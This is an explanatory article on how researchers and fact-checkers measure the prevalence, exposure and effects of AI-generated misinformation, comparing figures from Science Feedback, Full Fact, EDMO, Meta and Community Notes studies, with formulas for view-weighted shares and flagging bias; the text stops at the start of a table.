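# How much AI-generated misinformation do people see? Measuring its prevalence, exposure and effects

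## What a measurement of AI-generated misinformation consists of

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Generative AI systems, which create text, images, audio and video on request, have made some kinds of it very cheap to produce. Researchers, fact-checking organisations and social media companies have tried to measure how much misinformation people see online and how much of it comes from AI. Estimates of misinformation's share of what people see range from a fraction of 1% to about a quarter, and estimates of AI's share of that misinformation range from under 1% to about a quarter.

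Much of this variation in estimates comes from people measuring different things under the same name. This problem predates current AI tools. According to Axios' *The search for misinformation's measure* from December 2020, any count of misinformation needs a clear definition, a way to divide the material into countable units, and access to the platforms' data. Counting AI-generated misinformation also requires a way to tell which items a machine made. Measuring what AI has changed also requires an estimate of what people would have seen without it, which counting alone can't supply.

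### One false doctor, and the vocabulary

In one YouTube video, a "Dr. Isabela Navarro", in a white coat and with diplomas on show, tells viewers that honey can raise testosterone levels in humans. Some researchers have explored the effect in rats, but no solid evidence supports it in people. Dr. Navarro is an AI-generated avatar. Fact-checkers came across her while working on Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, a study by a consortium of fact-checking and research groups that covered six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. By then the video had 61,700 views. The channel had 27,800 subscribers, made money on YouTube, and carried no label identifying the doctor as AI-generated.

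The video is misinformation because its claim is misleading. It is harder to tell whether it is also *disinformation*. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation reserves that word for material that people spread "for economic gain or to intentionally deceive the public". A money-making channel whose every video stars the same invented doctor seems to fit that definition, but this is a guess about the maker's motives, and most posts give a fact-checker much less evidence of intent. Fact-checkers can identify misinformation at scale only if they leave out intent, so Science Feedback counted all false or misleading posts together.

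*AI-generated misinformation* is misinformation whose text, image, audio or video a generative AI system produced or substantially altered. An item must be both misinformation and AI-generated, and many items are only one of these. An old photograph of a real flood, with a caption claiming that the flood happened yesterday, is misinformation with no AI in it. A post in which somebody announces a real promotion in sentences that a chatbot wrote is AI-generated and true. The definition depends on how the material was made, regardless of where the idea came from. A person may well have thought up the honey claim and written the script, but the AI certainly supplied the doctor. Whether an alteration is "substantial" is a judgement call, so two careful people will sometimes classify the same video differently. A video of a human speaker with an AI-cleaned soundtrack probably falls outside the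 definition, while one with a cloned voice falls inside it.

*Exposure* means people seeing an item, and it is usually counted in views. A view is a fairly crude unit, because one person can account for several, and a viewer who scrolls away after a moment may count the same as one who watches to the end and shares the video. Exposure can also be measured in minutes. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) measured the time Americans spent on different kinds of media.

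*Prevalence* is the share of a stated body of content, the denominator, that is misinformation. It can't be interpreted unless the denominator is known. One dubious video about honey had 61,700 views, which sounds like a lot but is roughly three in a million of the about 18 billion views on posts gathered by Science Feedback. Those posts came mostly from keyword searches on five topics (health, climate change, migration, national politics and the Russia–Ukraine war), so the video's share of everything people watched that month would be smaller still.

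The broadest term is *footprint*. It covers how much AI-generated misinformation exists in society, how much of it people see, and what it changes, all compared with a world without the AI.

### Items, views and effects

Those last three quantities can change independently, but people often conflate them in public debate, for example by treating a rise in the number of fakes as a rise in the number of people fooled.

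Items can exist in large numbers with hardly anyone seeing them. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, describes Doppelganger, a covert influence operation that runs a vast web of fake websites. Meta says it stopped the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to target the US in October and November 2024 before any user saw the content. If so, a count of attempts would have shown a large campaign even though it got very few views on Meta's apps.

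The number of items can also be expected to grow faster than views as production gets cheaper, because people have limited time for media. Allen and colleagues estimated that Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on all media, a figure that stayed fairly stable over the three years they studied, 2016 to 2018. New items have to compete for those same minutes, so a tenfold rise in output may bring much less than a tenfold rise in exposure. Exposure could still rise if the new items attract more attention than the ones they displace, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that, among posts that X users had flagged as misleading, AI-generated images appeared in the most-engaged 1% about one and a half times as often as their share of those posts would predict.

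Views are a poor guide to effects. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered false information, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged that 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as financial loss to scams or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. The 112 pieces are not a representative sample, so the proportion can't be generalised to all AI fakes. The ratings are also expert judgments of what an item could do, and the analysts did not observe whether viewers changed their minds.

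Allen and colleagues found very little fake news in Americans' media use, but they said that prevalence alone cannot settle questions of influence, because rare content could still matter if each exposure did unusual damage or if a small group of people received most of it. The Dr. Navarro video counts as one item and 61,700 views. How many viewers believed the claim, or bought honey instead of seeing a real doctor, is unknown and cannot be determined from the video and its statistics.

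### The chain

Views are the natural place to start building, because they sit between the items and the effects and because one can break them into parts:

$$V_{AI} = V \times t \times m \times a$$

Here $V$ is the number of views on a platform over some period, $t$ is the share of those views that went to the topics under study, $m$ is the share of views on those topics that went to misinformation, and $a$, the AI share, is the share of those misinformation views that went to AI-generated content. The product $V_{AI}$ is the number of views that AI-generated misinformation received on those topics.

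Science Feedback estimated two of the terms for TikTok, $m$ at 25.0% and $a$ at 24%. Multiplying them gives about 6% as the share of views on the five topics that went to misinformation containing AI-generated images or video. The same calculation for YouTube (12.3% and 19%) gives a little over 2%.

Converting that 6% into a share of everything people watch on TikTok requires $t$, which the study did not estimate. For illustration, suppose the five topics took 4.2% of TikTok views, which is the share of online time that Allen and colleagues found going to news. AI-generated misinformation on those topics would then make up about 0.25% of all views, or one in four hundred, and misinformation of every origin about 1%. The topics' share could be higher, because people watch many health videos that nobody would call news. If it were 20%, the two figures would be 1.2% and 5%. Neither value is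 a measurement of $t$. These examples show how an estimate of "a quarter" and an estimate of "a fraction of one percent" can both be roughly right, with most of the difference between them due to $t$, which neither headline mentions.

The formula holds only if each share is weighted by views and applies to the same platform, period and population as the term before it. Multiplying an AI share from a British charity's caseload by a misinformation share from TikTok gives a meaningless number. An error in any share changes the estimate in proportion, so if fact-checkers catch only half of the AI-made items, the estimate comes out at half the true value. The 24% for TikTok covers only images and video, because people can't reliably spot AI-written text by eye, and that alone probably makes it too low. The formula also leaves out misinformation outside the chosen topics, such as a fake celebrity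 death or an investment scam.

Two more steps lead from views to AI's own contribution:

$$\text{effect of AI} = (V_{AI} - V_0) \times e$$

$V_0$, the *counterfactual*, is the number of views that misinformation would have drawn in place of the AI items if the AI tools had not existed. Without avatar software, the person behind Dr. Navarro might have hired an actor or read the script on camera, and drawn, say, 50,000 views. AI would then have added 11,700 of the 61,700 views. If the person had made no video and nothing similar had taken its place, AI would have added all 61,700.

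The last term, $e$, is the average effect of one view, in whatever unit the investigator chooses, such as a change in belief, a purchase or a vote. Using a single $e$ is a simplification. If an AI-generated avatar in a white coat convinces more people than a real man in his kitchen does, AI has an effect even where it adds no views, and the investigator has to weight $V_{AI}$ and $V_0$ by separate effects before subtracting. The simple form is still useful, mostly because it shows that AI can have a small effect even when $V_{AI}$ is large, either because $V_0$ is nearly as large or because $e$ is tiny.

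### Six published figures

Two of the best-known recent numbers come from outside academic research. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) gives the share of AI-generated false content among the things the charity checks. The figure for LinkedIn, reported in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, comes from Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. Pangram drew on about a million posts from five platforms, and according to the trade news site PPC Land, the posts came from users who had agreed to share their scans. Here are those two numbers beside four others that people often quote with them.

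| Figure | What the counters counted | Out of what total | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Time on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had listed as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news | All daily media use by Americans, television included, 2016–2018 | Allen and colleagues |
| 25% | False or misleading posts, whoever or whatever made them, weighted by views | TikTok posts on five topics in four EU countries, October 2025 | Science Feedback |
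| Nearly a quarter | AI-generated false content | Everything the charity fact-checks, as of October 2026 | Full Fact |
| Under 1% | Fact-checkers' ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics | All fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during major elections in 2024 | Meta, in Clegg |
| 12.8% | AI-generated videos | About 86,000 video entries that X users had flagged as misleading, January 2021 to January 2026 | Chrysidis and colleagues |
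| 41% | Posts that a detector flagged as AI-written, true or false | LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words that Pangram's users had scanned | Pangram, in The Decoder |

These figures are estimates of different terms in the chain. The TikTok figure is $m$. The American figure is close to $t \times m$, but it is in minutes instead of views, includes television, and has nothing to do with AI. The figures from Full Fact, Meta and X are all versions of $a$, each for a different pool of flagged material, and none of them weights items by how many people saw them. None of the six figures is an estimate of $V_{AI}$, $V_0$ or $e$.

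Three of these figures are close to a quarter and easy to confuse, but they measure different things. On TikTok, 25% of topical posts contained misinformation, and 24% of the platform's misinformation was made with AI. Full Fact's "nearly a quarter" is the AI-made share of one charity's workload.

LinkedIn's 41%, the largest number in the table, is based on posts that Pangram's software judged to be written by AI, whether true or false. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts with a related detector. The heaviest users of AI wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, against 5.9% for the lightest users, and wrote more about jobs. Science Feedback estimated that about 1% of LinkedIn posts on its five topics were misinformation, the lowest share of the six platforms. Even if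 AI had written all of them, AI-generated misinformation would have been only about 1% of posts on those topics in the countries and month of the study. The fact-checkers found no AI-generated misinformation on LinkedIn, but they looked only for synthetic images and video, while Pangram flags only text.

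## What counts as misinformation, and out of what total

Researchers define misinformation differently and measure it against different totals, usually for good reasons. Two teams can therefore publish very different percentages for the same feed.

### Four definitions and one headline

In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. The report was accurate, but there was no evidence at that point that the vaccine had caused the death, and the headline suggested that it had. The article became the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of that year, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Researchers use at least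 four definitions of misinformation, and this article meets some of them but not others.

Most studies of what people see online identify misinformation by its source, as Budak, Nyhan and colleagues point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). Researchers use a list of untrustworthy websites and count every visit to a listed site as exposure. This takes little work, because nobody has to read the articles and researchers can apply one list to years of browsing records. By this definition the *Tribune* article doesn't count as misinformation, since the *Tribune* is a reputable newspaper. The method also counts accurate football scores as misinformation if a listed site publishes them, and it misses false articles in good newspapers and false posts that link to nothing.

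Other researchers count only individual claims that fact-checkers have rated false. This excludes the football scores, but fact-checkers have time to check only some of what people post, and the rest isn't counted as misinformation. Platforms also often exempt politicians from fact-checking, as Jennifer Allen and David Rand note in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*. Again, the *Tribune* article isn't counted, because it contains no false statement.

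The APA prefers a wider definition, which covers any headline or claim that shows evidence of manipulation, regardless of who published it, what they intended or whether anybody has fact-checked it. It gives the *Tribune* headline as an example. The drawback is that somebody has to judge what a headline suggests to its readers, and experts disagree about that. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist and one of Budak's co-authors, said in an article on the Pulitzer Center's website that he didn't think it was "useful" to call the *Tribune* story misinformation.

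Allen and Rand suggest settling such cases by showing people the content in an experiment and testing whether it changes their beliefs on the subject. That would make the judgement less subjective, but it would also make the definition depend on the effect, so items that change nobody's mind would drop out of the count. Multiplying the remaining views by an effect per view would then count some of the effect twice.

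The fourth definition includes *borderline* content, which supports a false narrative without necessarily making a false claim. Science Feedback's fact-checkers gave this label to a post on X insinuating that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly control the Polish government. Insinuations are hard to refute, so a count that leaves out borderline content will miss a lot of careful propaganda, though including it comes closer to grading people's opinions. Science Feedback defines misinformation as content "stating or clearly implying" a false or misleading claim, so its fact-checkers could disagree about the *Tribune* article. One might think the headline clearly implies that the vaccine killed the doctor, and another might think it only hints at this and choose borderline.

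### What a count of links leaves out

Allen and colleagues' estimate that fake news took up 0.15% of Americans' media time is a source-level figure, and quite a robust one for its kind. Their list included hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart as well as outright frauds, but stricter definitions made no noticeable difference to their main conclusions. The choice of list mattered more when they counted people instead of minutes. About 2% of their desktop panel consumed more fake news than mainstream news, and this fell to just under 1% when they left out the hyperpartisan sites.

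Even a broad list of publishers misses material that isn't tied to a website. Allen and colleagues estimated how much fake news people saw on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit by calculating what fraction of the links people followed out of each platform led to listed publishers. If someone spent ten minutes looking at photographs with false captions and clicked on nothing, those ten minutes would have counted toward the total for social media, but the photographs would not have counted toward the estimate for fake news.

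Yang, Hindman and Davis (2023) argue in *Visual misinformation is widespread on Facebook, and often undercounted by researchers* that earlier studies often undercounted visual misinformation, and that images are a bigger source of misinformation on Facebook than links to fake news sites. *Visual Misinformation on Facebook* (2023) reports their evidence. They collected 13.7 million posts from about 14,500 pages and 11,500 public groups between August and October 2020, just before the US presidential election. These posts drew nearly all of the engagement with public political content on Facebook in the US. The researchers used software to find duplicate images and recognise politicians' faces, then examined samples of 1,000 images. They found misinformation in 23% of the political images and 20% of the images that showed political figures.

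The 23% and 0.15% are shares of different totals, so the gap between them doesn't mean the earlier researchers were wrong by a factor of 150. The 23% is a share of political images on public pages and groups, while Allen's total also includes holiday photographs, video games and television. Misleading images could easily be a quarter of all political images and still take up well under 1% of a person's day. The narrower criticism does hold, because counting links to listed sites would have missed nearly all of these misleading images.

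Both figures are baselines from before generative AI came into wide use. Allen's data end in 2018, and Yang's about two years before the release of ChatGPT. Subtracting either figure from Science Feedback's October 2025 measurement would not show what AI has added, because the countries, platforms, definitions and totals all differ. A fairer comparison is with Science Feedback's own first round, from the spring of 2025. Between the two rounds, misinformation's share rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, while it stayed broadly stable on Facebook, X and Instagram. This comparison can't show the change from before AI to after it either, since people were already using AI video tools in early 2025.

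### One set of TikTok posts, five percentages

Science Feedback published two metrics, and a reader can use them to see what the definition does while everything else stays the same. Fact-checkers sorted the posts in a view-weighted sample into categories, five of which matter for the arithmetic. Three of them are misinformation, borderline and credible. *Abusive* posts contain hate speech, insults, spam or incitement but no misinformation, and *unverifiable* posts are mostly opinion. The main metric is

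$$P_{misinfo} = \frac{N_{misinfo}}{N_{misinfo} + N_{cred} + N_{unverif}} \times 100$$

where each $N$ is the number of posts with that label. For TikTok it comes to 25.0%. The wider metric is for what Science Feedback calls "problematic" content:

$$P_{prob} = \frac{N_{misinfo} + N_{bord} + N_{abus}}{N_{misinfo} + N_{bord} + N_{abus} + N_{cred} + N_{unverif}} \times 100$$

For TikTok this is 43.2%.

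Both formulas leave out posts that the fact-checkers considered irrelevant (entertainment, sport, satire), posts in other languages, posts they couldn't classify, and posts that disappeared before they could check them. Leaving out the posts that disappeared probably makes the platforms look slightly better than they are, because people had already seen those posts and moderators presumably remove more false posts than true ones.

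The formula for misinformation also excludes borderline and abusive posts from both the numerator and the denominator, but the published figures let us add them back to the total. If 43.2 of every 100 TikTok posts are problematic, the other 56.8 are credible or unverifiable. False and misleading posts make up 25% of the total when counted with only those 56.8, so there must be a third as many of them, or about 19. They are therefore about 19% of the posts in all five categories.

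Science Feedback gives a third figure in an appendix, 40.5% for misinformation and borderline content together. The same arithmetic then gives about 20 borderline posts in every 100 and fewer than 5 abusive ones. Most of the jump from 25% to 43% therefore comes from insinuation and selective truth, and very little from insults.

| Posts counted on top | Posts in the total | TikTok, October 2025 |
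|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | All five categories | About 19% (calculated from the published figures) |
| Misinformation | Misinformation, credible, unverifiable | 25.0% |
| Misinformation and borderline | The same two, plus credible and unverifiable | 40.5% |
| Misinformation, borderline and abusive | All five categories | 43.2% |
| Misinformation, borderline and abusive | The same three, plus credible only | 64% |

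Every row comes from the same labels on the same posts. A journalist who wanted an alarming number could correctly report that 64% of the content was problematic, as long as the article explained that the total excluded opinion posts.

Leaving borderline posts out of the total can also make a trend misleading. In a feed with 20 false posts, 20 borderline and 60 legitimate, the misinformation figure is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If the people behind ten of the false posts reword them as insinuations, and fact-checkers relabel them as borderline, the figure falls to 10 out of 70, about 14%. Problematic content (false plus borderline) stays at 40% of the feed. Science Feedback wants EU regulators to use its indicators as formal benchmarks for the platforms. A regulator who used only the misinformation figure would see a large improvement in this feed, although readers would still be getting much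 the same message.

The wider metric also has a weakness, because it mixes different problems and counts a racist insult the same as a fake cancer cure. The choice of metric affects how the platforms compare. X and YouTube are statistically close on misinformation, at 10.6% and 12.3%, but X is clearly worse on problematic content, at 31.8% against 27.0%. A critic and a defender of X could therefore each find a figure in the same report to support their case.

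Two fact-checkers who labelled the same posts independently agreed 85% of the time, and many of their disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable. Both metrics add these two categories together, so these disagreements don't change either result. They would change the 64% in the last row, where only credible posts are in the total.

### Forty-one seconds a day

Choosing a different total can change a figure even more than choosing a different definition. Allen and colleagues found that fake news took up 0.15% of the 460 minutes people spent on media each day, or about 41 seconds per person. Those 41 seconds were also about 0.3% of the 227 minutes people spent online, 1% of their time with news of all kinds, and roughly 7% of the 9.7 minutes they spent on news online. The largest of these percentages is nearly fifty times the smallest, though all four use the same definition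 of fake news.

The right total depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how much of people's attention fake news takes up should divide by all media time, while one who wants to know how reliable online news is should divide by online news. Science Feedback compared misinformation with other content on the same topics, on the advice of experts who had commented on the EU's plans for such indicators. There is a good reason for this, since a platform could otherwise lower its misinformation figure just by showing people more football clips. But a same-topic figure alone doesn't show how much misinformation an ordinary user sees in a day.

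If the five topics made up 5% of TikTok views (an assumption), the headline misinformation rate of 25% would amount to 1.25% of all views, or 12.5 in every 1,000. That treats the 950 views on other subjects as free of misinformation. If 1% of them contained some (another assumption), they would add 9.5 views and bring the total to 22, or 2.2%. Misinformation outside the five topics could therefore account for nearly as many views as misinformation within them, even if it were very rare.

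Many figures in public debate are quoted without a total. Budak and colleagues give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 presidential election, and newspapers repeated the number widely. Far fewer people noticed another estimate, that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Both estimates can be true, because the 126 million includes anyone who was reached by even one post in two years. Similarly, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the US in the first quarter of 2023 had 776 million views between them, which was 0.04% of all views.

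An average over all users can also be misleading, because exposure is very uneven. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, so the typical user saw far less than the average.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In June 2024 *Nature* published two articles in the same issue that appeared to contradict each other. Budak and colleagues reviewed behavioural research and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content online is low, and that most of it goes to "a narrow fringe" of people with strong motivations to look for it. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Later that year, Ecker, Tay and colleagues made a longer case in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024). They rejected what they called a "minimizing position", arguing that the prevalence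 of misinformation is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied" and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour.

Budak and colleagues support their position mainly with source-level studies. Around the 2016 election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. From 2017 to 2021, untrustworthy sites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic across the US, UK, France and Germany. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues blame some of the confusion on researchers and reporters who measure what people share in public instead of what they see. In one US study, 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news websites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. They warn that nearly all of this evidence comes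 from the US and Western Europe, and they expect higher levels of misinformation elsewhere.

The two sides disagree about prevalence mostly because they define misinformation differently. Jon Roozenbeek, one of Ecker's co-authors, told the reporter who interviewed Nyhan that if misinformation means fabricated news, "then you don't really see it very much". Another co-author, Sander van der Linden, debated the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks people exaggerate the problem, on Borel and Rothschild's podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024). Both accepted that fake news in the strict sense makes up about 1% to 5% of the news people consume. Van der Linden's higher figures, such as 20% or 30% of health content in people's feeds, cover misleading material more broadly.

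Budak and colleagues acknowledge that politicians and the mainstream press, especially television, often spread false claims to much larger audiences than those claims reach directly online. They would probably agree with Ecker about how many people watched Donald Trump say on television that the 2020 election was stolen, but they don't include those viewers when they measure exposure on social media.

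Allen and Rand wrote of the two *Nature* articles that the debate "largely hinges on definitions". Allen was also the lead author of the 0.15% study, and by 2024 she was arguing, consistently with that study, that fake news in the narrow sense is only a small part of what misinforms people. In a study of vaccine content on Facebook, she and Rand had found that misleading stories, many of them from reputable outlets, did far more to put people off vaccination than posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

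Three disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition. The largest is about effects. Budak and colleagues see no compelling evidence that exposure to false content on social media causes large social harms, while Ecker and colleagues say that misinformation does change what people believe and do. Mercier is doubtful because researchers have found very small effects from advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytising, and he sees no reason why misinformation should work better. Van der Linden replies that a small effect on a vulnerable group can be enough to change the result of an election decided by a few percentage points.

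They also disagree about total exposure. Nobody has added up the misinformation one person sees across several apps, television and conversations with friends, and van der Linden suspects that current estimates are much too low. This is partly because platforms keep their data private, and he thinks they would publish it if it made them look good. That is weak evidence, since companies also withhold data because of privacy, cost and legal risk, whatever the data show.

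The third disagreement is about whether exposure is still limited to a fringe when misleading but true content is counted. Most of Budak's evidence for concentration comes from lists of dubious websites and extremist channels, which have small and committed audiences. The *Tribune* story was the most shared on Facebook for three months, so its audience can hardly have been a fringe. But one story can't show how evenly such content spreads. That would take records of which users saw which posts, and Science Feedback's sample includes posts and view counts but not who the viewers were.

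## Counting what fact-checkers and users flag

The easiest way to estimate AI's share of misinformation is to take items that fact-checkers or users have already flagged as false and count how many were made with AI. This needs no data from the platforms, and the flaggers have already decided what counts as misinformation. But flagged items aren't a random sample. The estimate will be too high if people flag AI-made fakes more readily than other kinds, and too low if they tend to miss them.

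### How a post gets flagged

In October 2025 thieves robbed the Louvre in Paris. AI-generated videos of the theft were among the four false stories that spread most widely in the EU that month, according to *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). EDMO is an EU-funded network that collects monthly figures from fact-checking organisations.

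A fact-checker had to notice one of those videos before it could enter EDMO's figures, and people mostly notice what is already in the news. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking, said in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Who you gonna call?* that virtually all newsworthy crises become targets for disinformation, at least while traditional media give them prominence. Platforms also influence what fact-checkers see. On Meta's apps, software queues suspicious posts for outside fact-checkers. Rappler reported Clegg as saying that the company's systems treat a post the same whether "a robot or a human being" made it. The queue still isn't a random sample, because Meta's nearly 100 fact-checking partners address viral misinformation, according to its *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet*, so a fake with few views has little chance of being checked.

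The fact-checker then had to decide that the video could be checked. A film of a burglary is much easier to check than an insinuation about who secretly runs a country. After that, somebody had to choose this video over everything else that had turned up that week. The 32 organisations that sent figures for May 2026 published 1,558 fact-checks, according to EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026). That is about 49 each, or three every two days. Finally, the fact-checker had to find evidence that the video was fake, and publish it.

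Users of X follow a similar process in Community Notes, the platform's system for attaching corrections to posts. A contributor writes a note, other users rate it, and X displays it under the post only if raters with different political views agree that it helps. Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the busiest 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of the notes, and that only about 11.5% of proposed notes won enough agreement to be published. Which posts get flagged therefore depends a lot on what a fairly small group of people finds worth correcting.

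### Counts from professional fact-checkers

The share of Full Fact's checks involving AI has grown fast, reaching nearly a quarter by October 2026. The charity's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* reports that its fact-checkers suspected AI in four checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, though they warned that this was not a rigorous count.

The 112 AI items that Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed included fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots, and the analysts judged 18 of them only narrowly inaccurate. Measuring AI items as a share of all fact-checks gives a narrowly inaccurate item the same weight as a convincing deepfake of a prime minister. Full Fact also found in its 2026 report that people misuse genuine information more often than they fabricate things outright, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes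 raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

Meta's "less than 1%" for the 2024 elections may not be the same kind of number, because Clegg restricted the AI items to elections, politics and social topics but apparently did not restrict the total. An AI-generated advert for a fake cure would then count in the total but not among the AI items. If, say, 30% of all fact-checked misinformation was about those topics, a figure of 1% would mean that just over 3% of the misinformation on them was AI-generated.

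The figure covers major elections in eleven places, including the US, India, Indonesia, Brazil and the EU, but only on Meta's apps. Clegg noted that fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead. The figure is also two years old, and video generators have improved a lot since then. It is good evidence that AI fakes were a small part of what Meta's fact-checkers dealt with in 2024, but it can't be used as an estimate for 2026.

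EDMO's figures are more useful for tracking change. The network sends a questionnaire to its 55 member organisations each month, and 32 to 34 of them replied in each of the months below. The April figures come from EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026).

| Month | Fact-checks published | On AI content | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
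| March 2026 | | | About 20% (six points above April) |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |

October's 12% was a record at the time, and EDMO expected the share to keep rising. It reached about 20% in March but fell to slightly below October's level by May, the last month in the series. In July 2026 the network replaced the briefs with a new monthly report that also covers countries outside the EU and Norway (EDMO, *FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026), so later figures won't be directly comparable.

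EDMO counts fact-checking articles, and several organisations often check the same item. In October 2025, fact-checkers in eight countries dealt with a false story that Hamburg had banned music lessons in its schools. One fake can therefore be counted eight times. This may inflate the count of AI images more than that of written claims, because pictures can spread across borders without translation.

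Different pools of fact-checks can give very different AI shares for the same month. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI involved in 94 of 379 fact-checked claims worldwide (25%) in May 2026, compared with EDMO's 11%. Both figures come from professional fact-checks, but ImageWhisperer's sample is shaky because it had shrunk by 56% from the previous period.

### Two counts from Community Notes

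Chrysidis and colleagues built a dataset called CONVEX from X's public Community Notes. They took the 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 whose writers had called a post misleading, searched them for words such as "photo" and "footage", and downloaded the posts with matching notes. They couldn't include deleted posts or posts from suspended accounts. This left 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries, each pairing one note with its post.

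The researchers then sorted the entries into three types. They searched the notes for telltale phrases and gave each entry to Gemma 3, an AI model that can read both text and images. When the two labels differed, they ran the model again with the keyword label as a hint and took the majority label. They checked 600 entries by hand and agreed with 91% of the labels on AI images and 87% of those on AI videos.

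| Type | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned (real media in a misleading context) | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

The AI share of images and videos together is about 14%. Counting each post once would raise it a little, because posts with AI media attract fewer notes. A rough calculation from the average number of notes per post gives about 17% for images and 15% for videos.

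Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, used the same source and got a much lower figure. They kept only posts with a note that other users had rated helpful, leaving 91,452 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. They then used an OpenAI model, gpt-4-turbo, to classify whether each note referred to AI-generated content. It flagged 4,577 posts, or 5.06%.

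Some of the gap is because CONVEX contains only images and video, while Drolsbach and Pröllochs also included posts with neither. Their AI posts were 1.33 times as likely as the others to have media (about 93% versus about 70%), so AI posts made up about 6.5% of posts with media. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to timing, because CONVEX runs for another year, through 2025, when notes about AI images and videos surged after new generators came out.

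Drolsbach and Pröllochs also used the model to label a random sample of 1,500 AI posts and 1,500 others. It classified 30% of the AI posts as entertainment, compared with 17% of the others, and 2.3% as health, compared with 9.4%. If those proportions hold for the whole dataset, AI posts made up about 9% of the misleading entertainment posts and just over 1% of the misleading health posts. The model also rated the AI posts as slightly less believable and less harmful, though these ratings only estimate how people would react.

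The AI posts came from accounts with more followers on average (about 951,000 against 586,000), yet according to the paper's abstract they were more likely to come from smaller accounts. A few very large accounts raising the average may explain the mismatch, but it would be unwise to rely on either statement.

The 5% figure is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Three research assistants each judged whether 400 of the posts contained AI content. They said yes for 75% of the posts the model had labeled AI-generated and 22% of the posts it had labeled "other." Applied to the whole dataset, those rates would put the AI share at about 25%, because 22% of the nearly 87,000 "other" posts is about 19,000. The 25% is almost certainly too high. The assistants agreed only modestly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), and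 many of their yeses for "other" posts were probably mistakes.

A better reason to think that 5% is too low is that the model relied on the text of the notes, and in CONVEX about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images didn't explicitly mention AI. If the model missed all such posts, the true share would be a little over 8%.

### Correcting for selection

If researchers knew how much more readily people flag AI items than other items, they could correct for it. Suppose a platform holds $N$ false items, of which a share $p$ is AI-made. Let $f_{AI}$ be the probability that somebody flags an AI item and $f_{other}$ the probability that somebody flags any other false item. The flagged pool then contains $N p f_{AI}$ AI items and $N(1-p) f_{other}$ others. If $s$ is the AI share of that pool, dividing one number by the other gives

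$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times r, \qquad r = \frac{f_{AI}}{f_{other}}$$

The observed odds equal the true odds times the relative flagging rate, $r$. Odds are another way of writing a share, so a share of 5% equals odds of 5 to 95.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 false items are AI-made, a true AI share of 5%. If people flag 40% of the AI items and 10% of the others, the flagged pool contains 20 AI items and 95 others, so the AI share appears to be 17%. The size of this error depends only on the ratio of the two flagging rates, so rates of 4% and 1% would also give 17%.

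$r$ can reach four without an extreme difference at any step, because it is the product of the ratios at each step. If people are half as likely to notice an AI fake as another fake, but fact-checkers are twice as likely to judge it checkable, twice as likely to choose it and twice as likely to prove it false, $r$ is 0.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4.

The table applies the formula in reverse to show what the true AI share would be for four of the published figures, at several values of $r$. It treats Full Fact's "nearly a quarter" as 25%.

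| Published AI share | If AI items are half as likely to be flagged | Twice as likely | Four times as likely |
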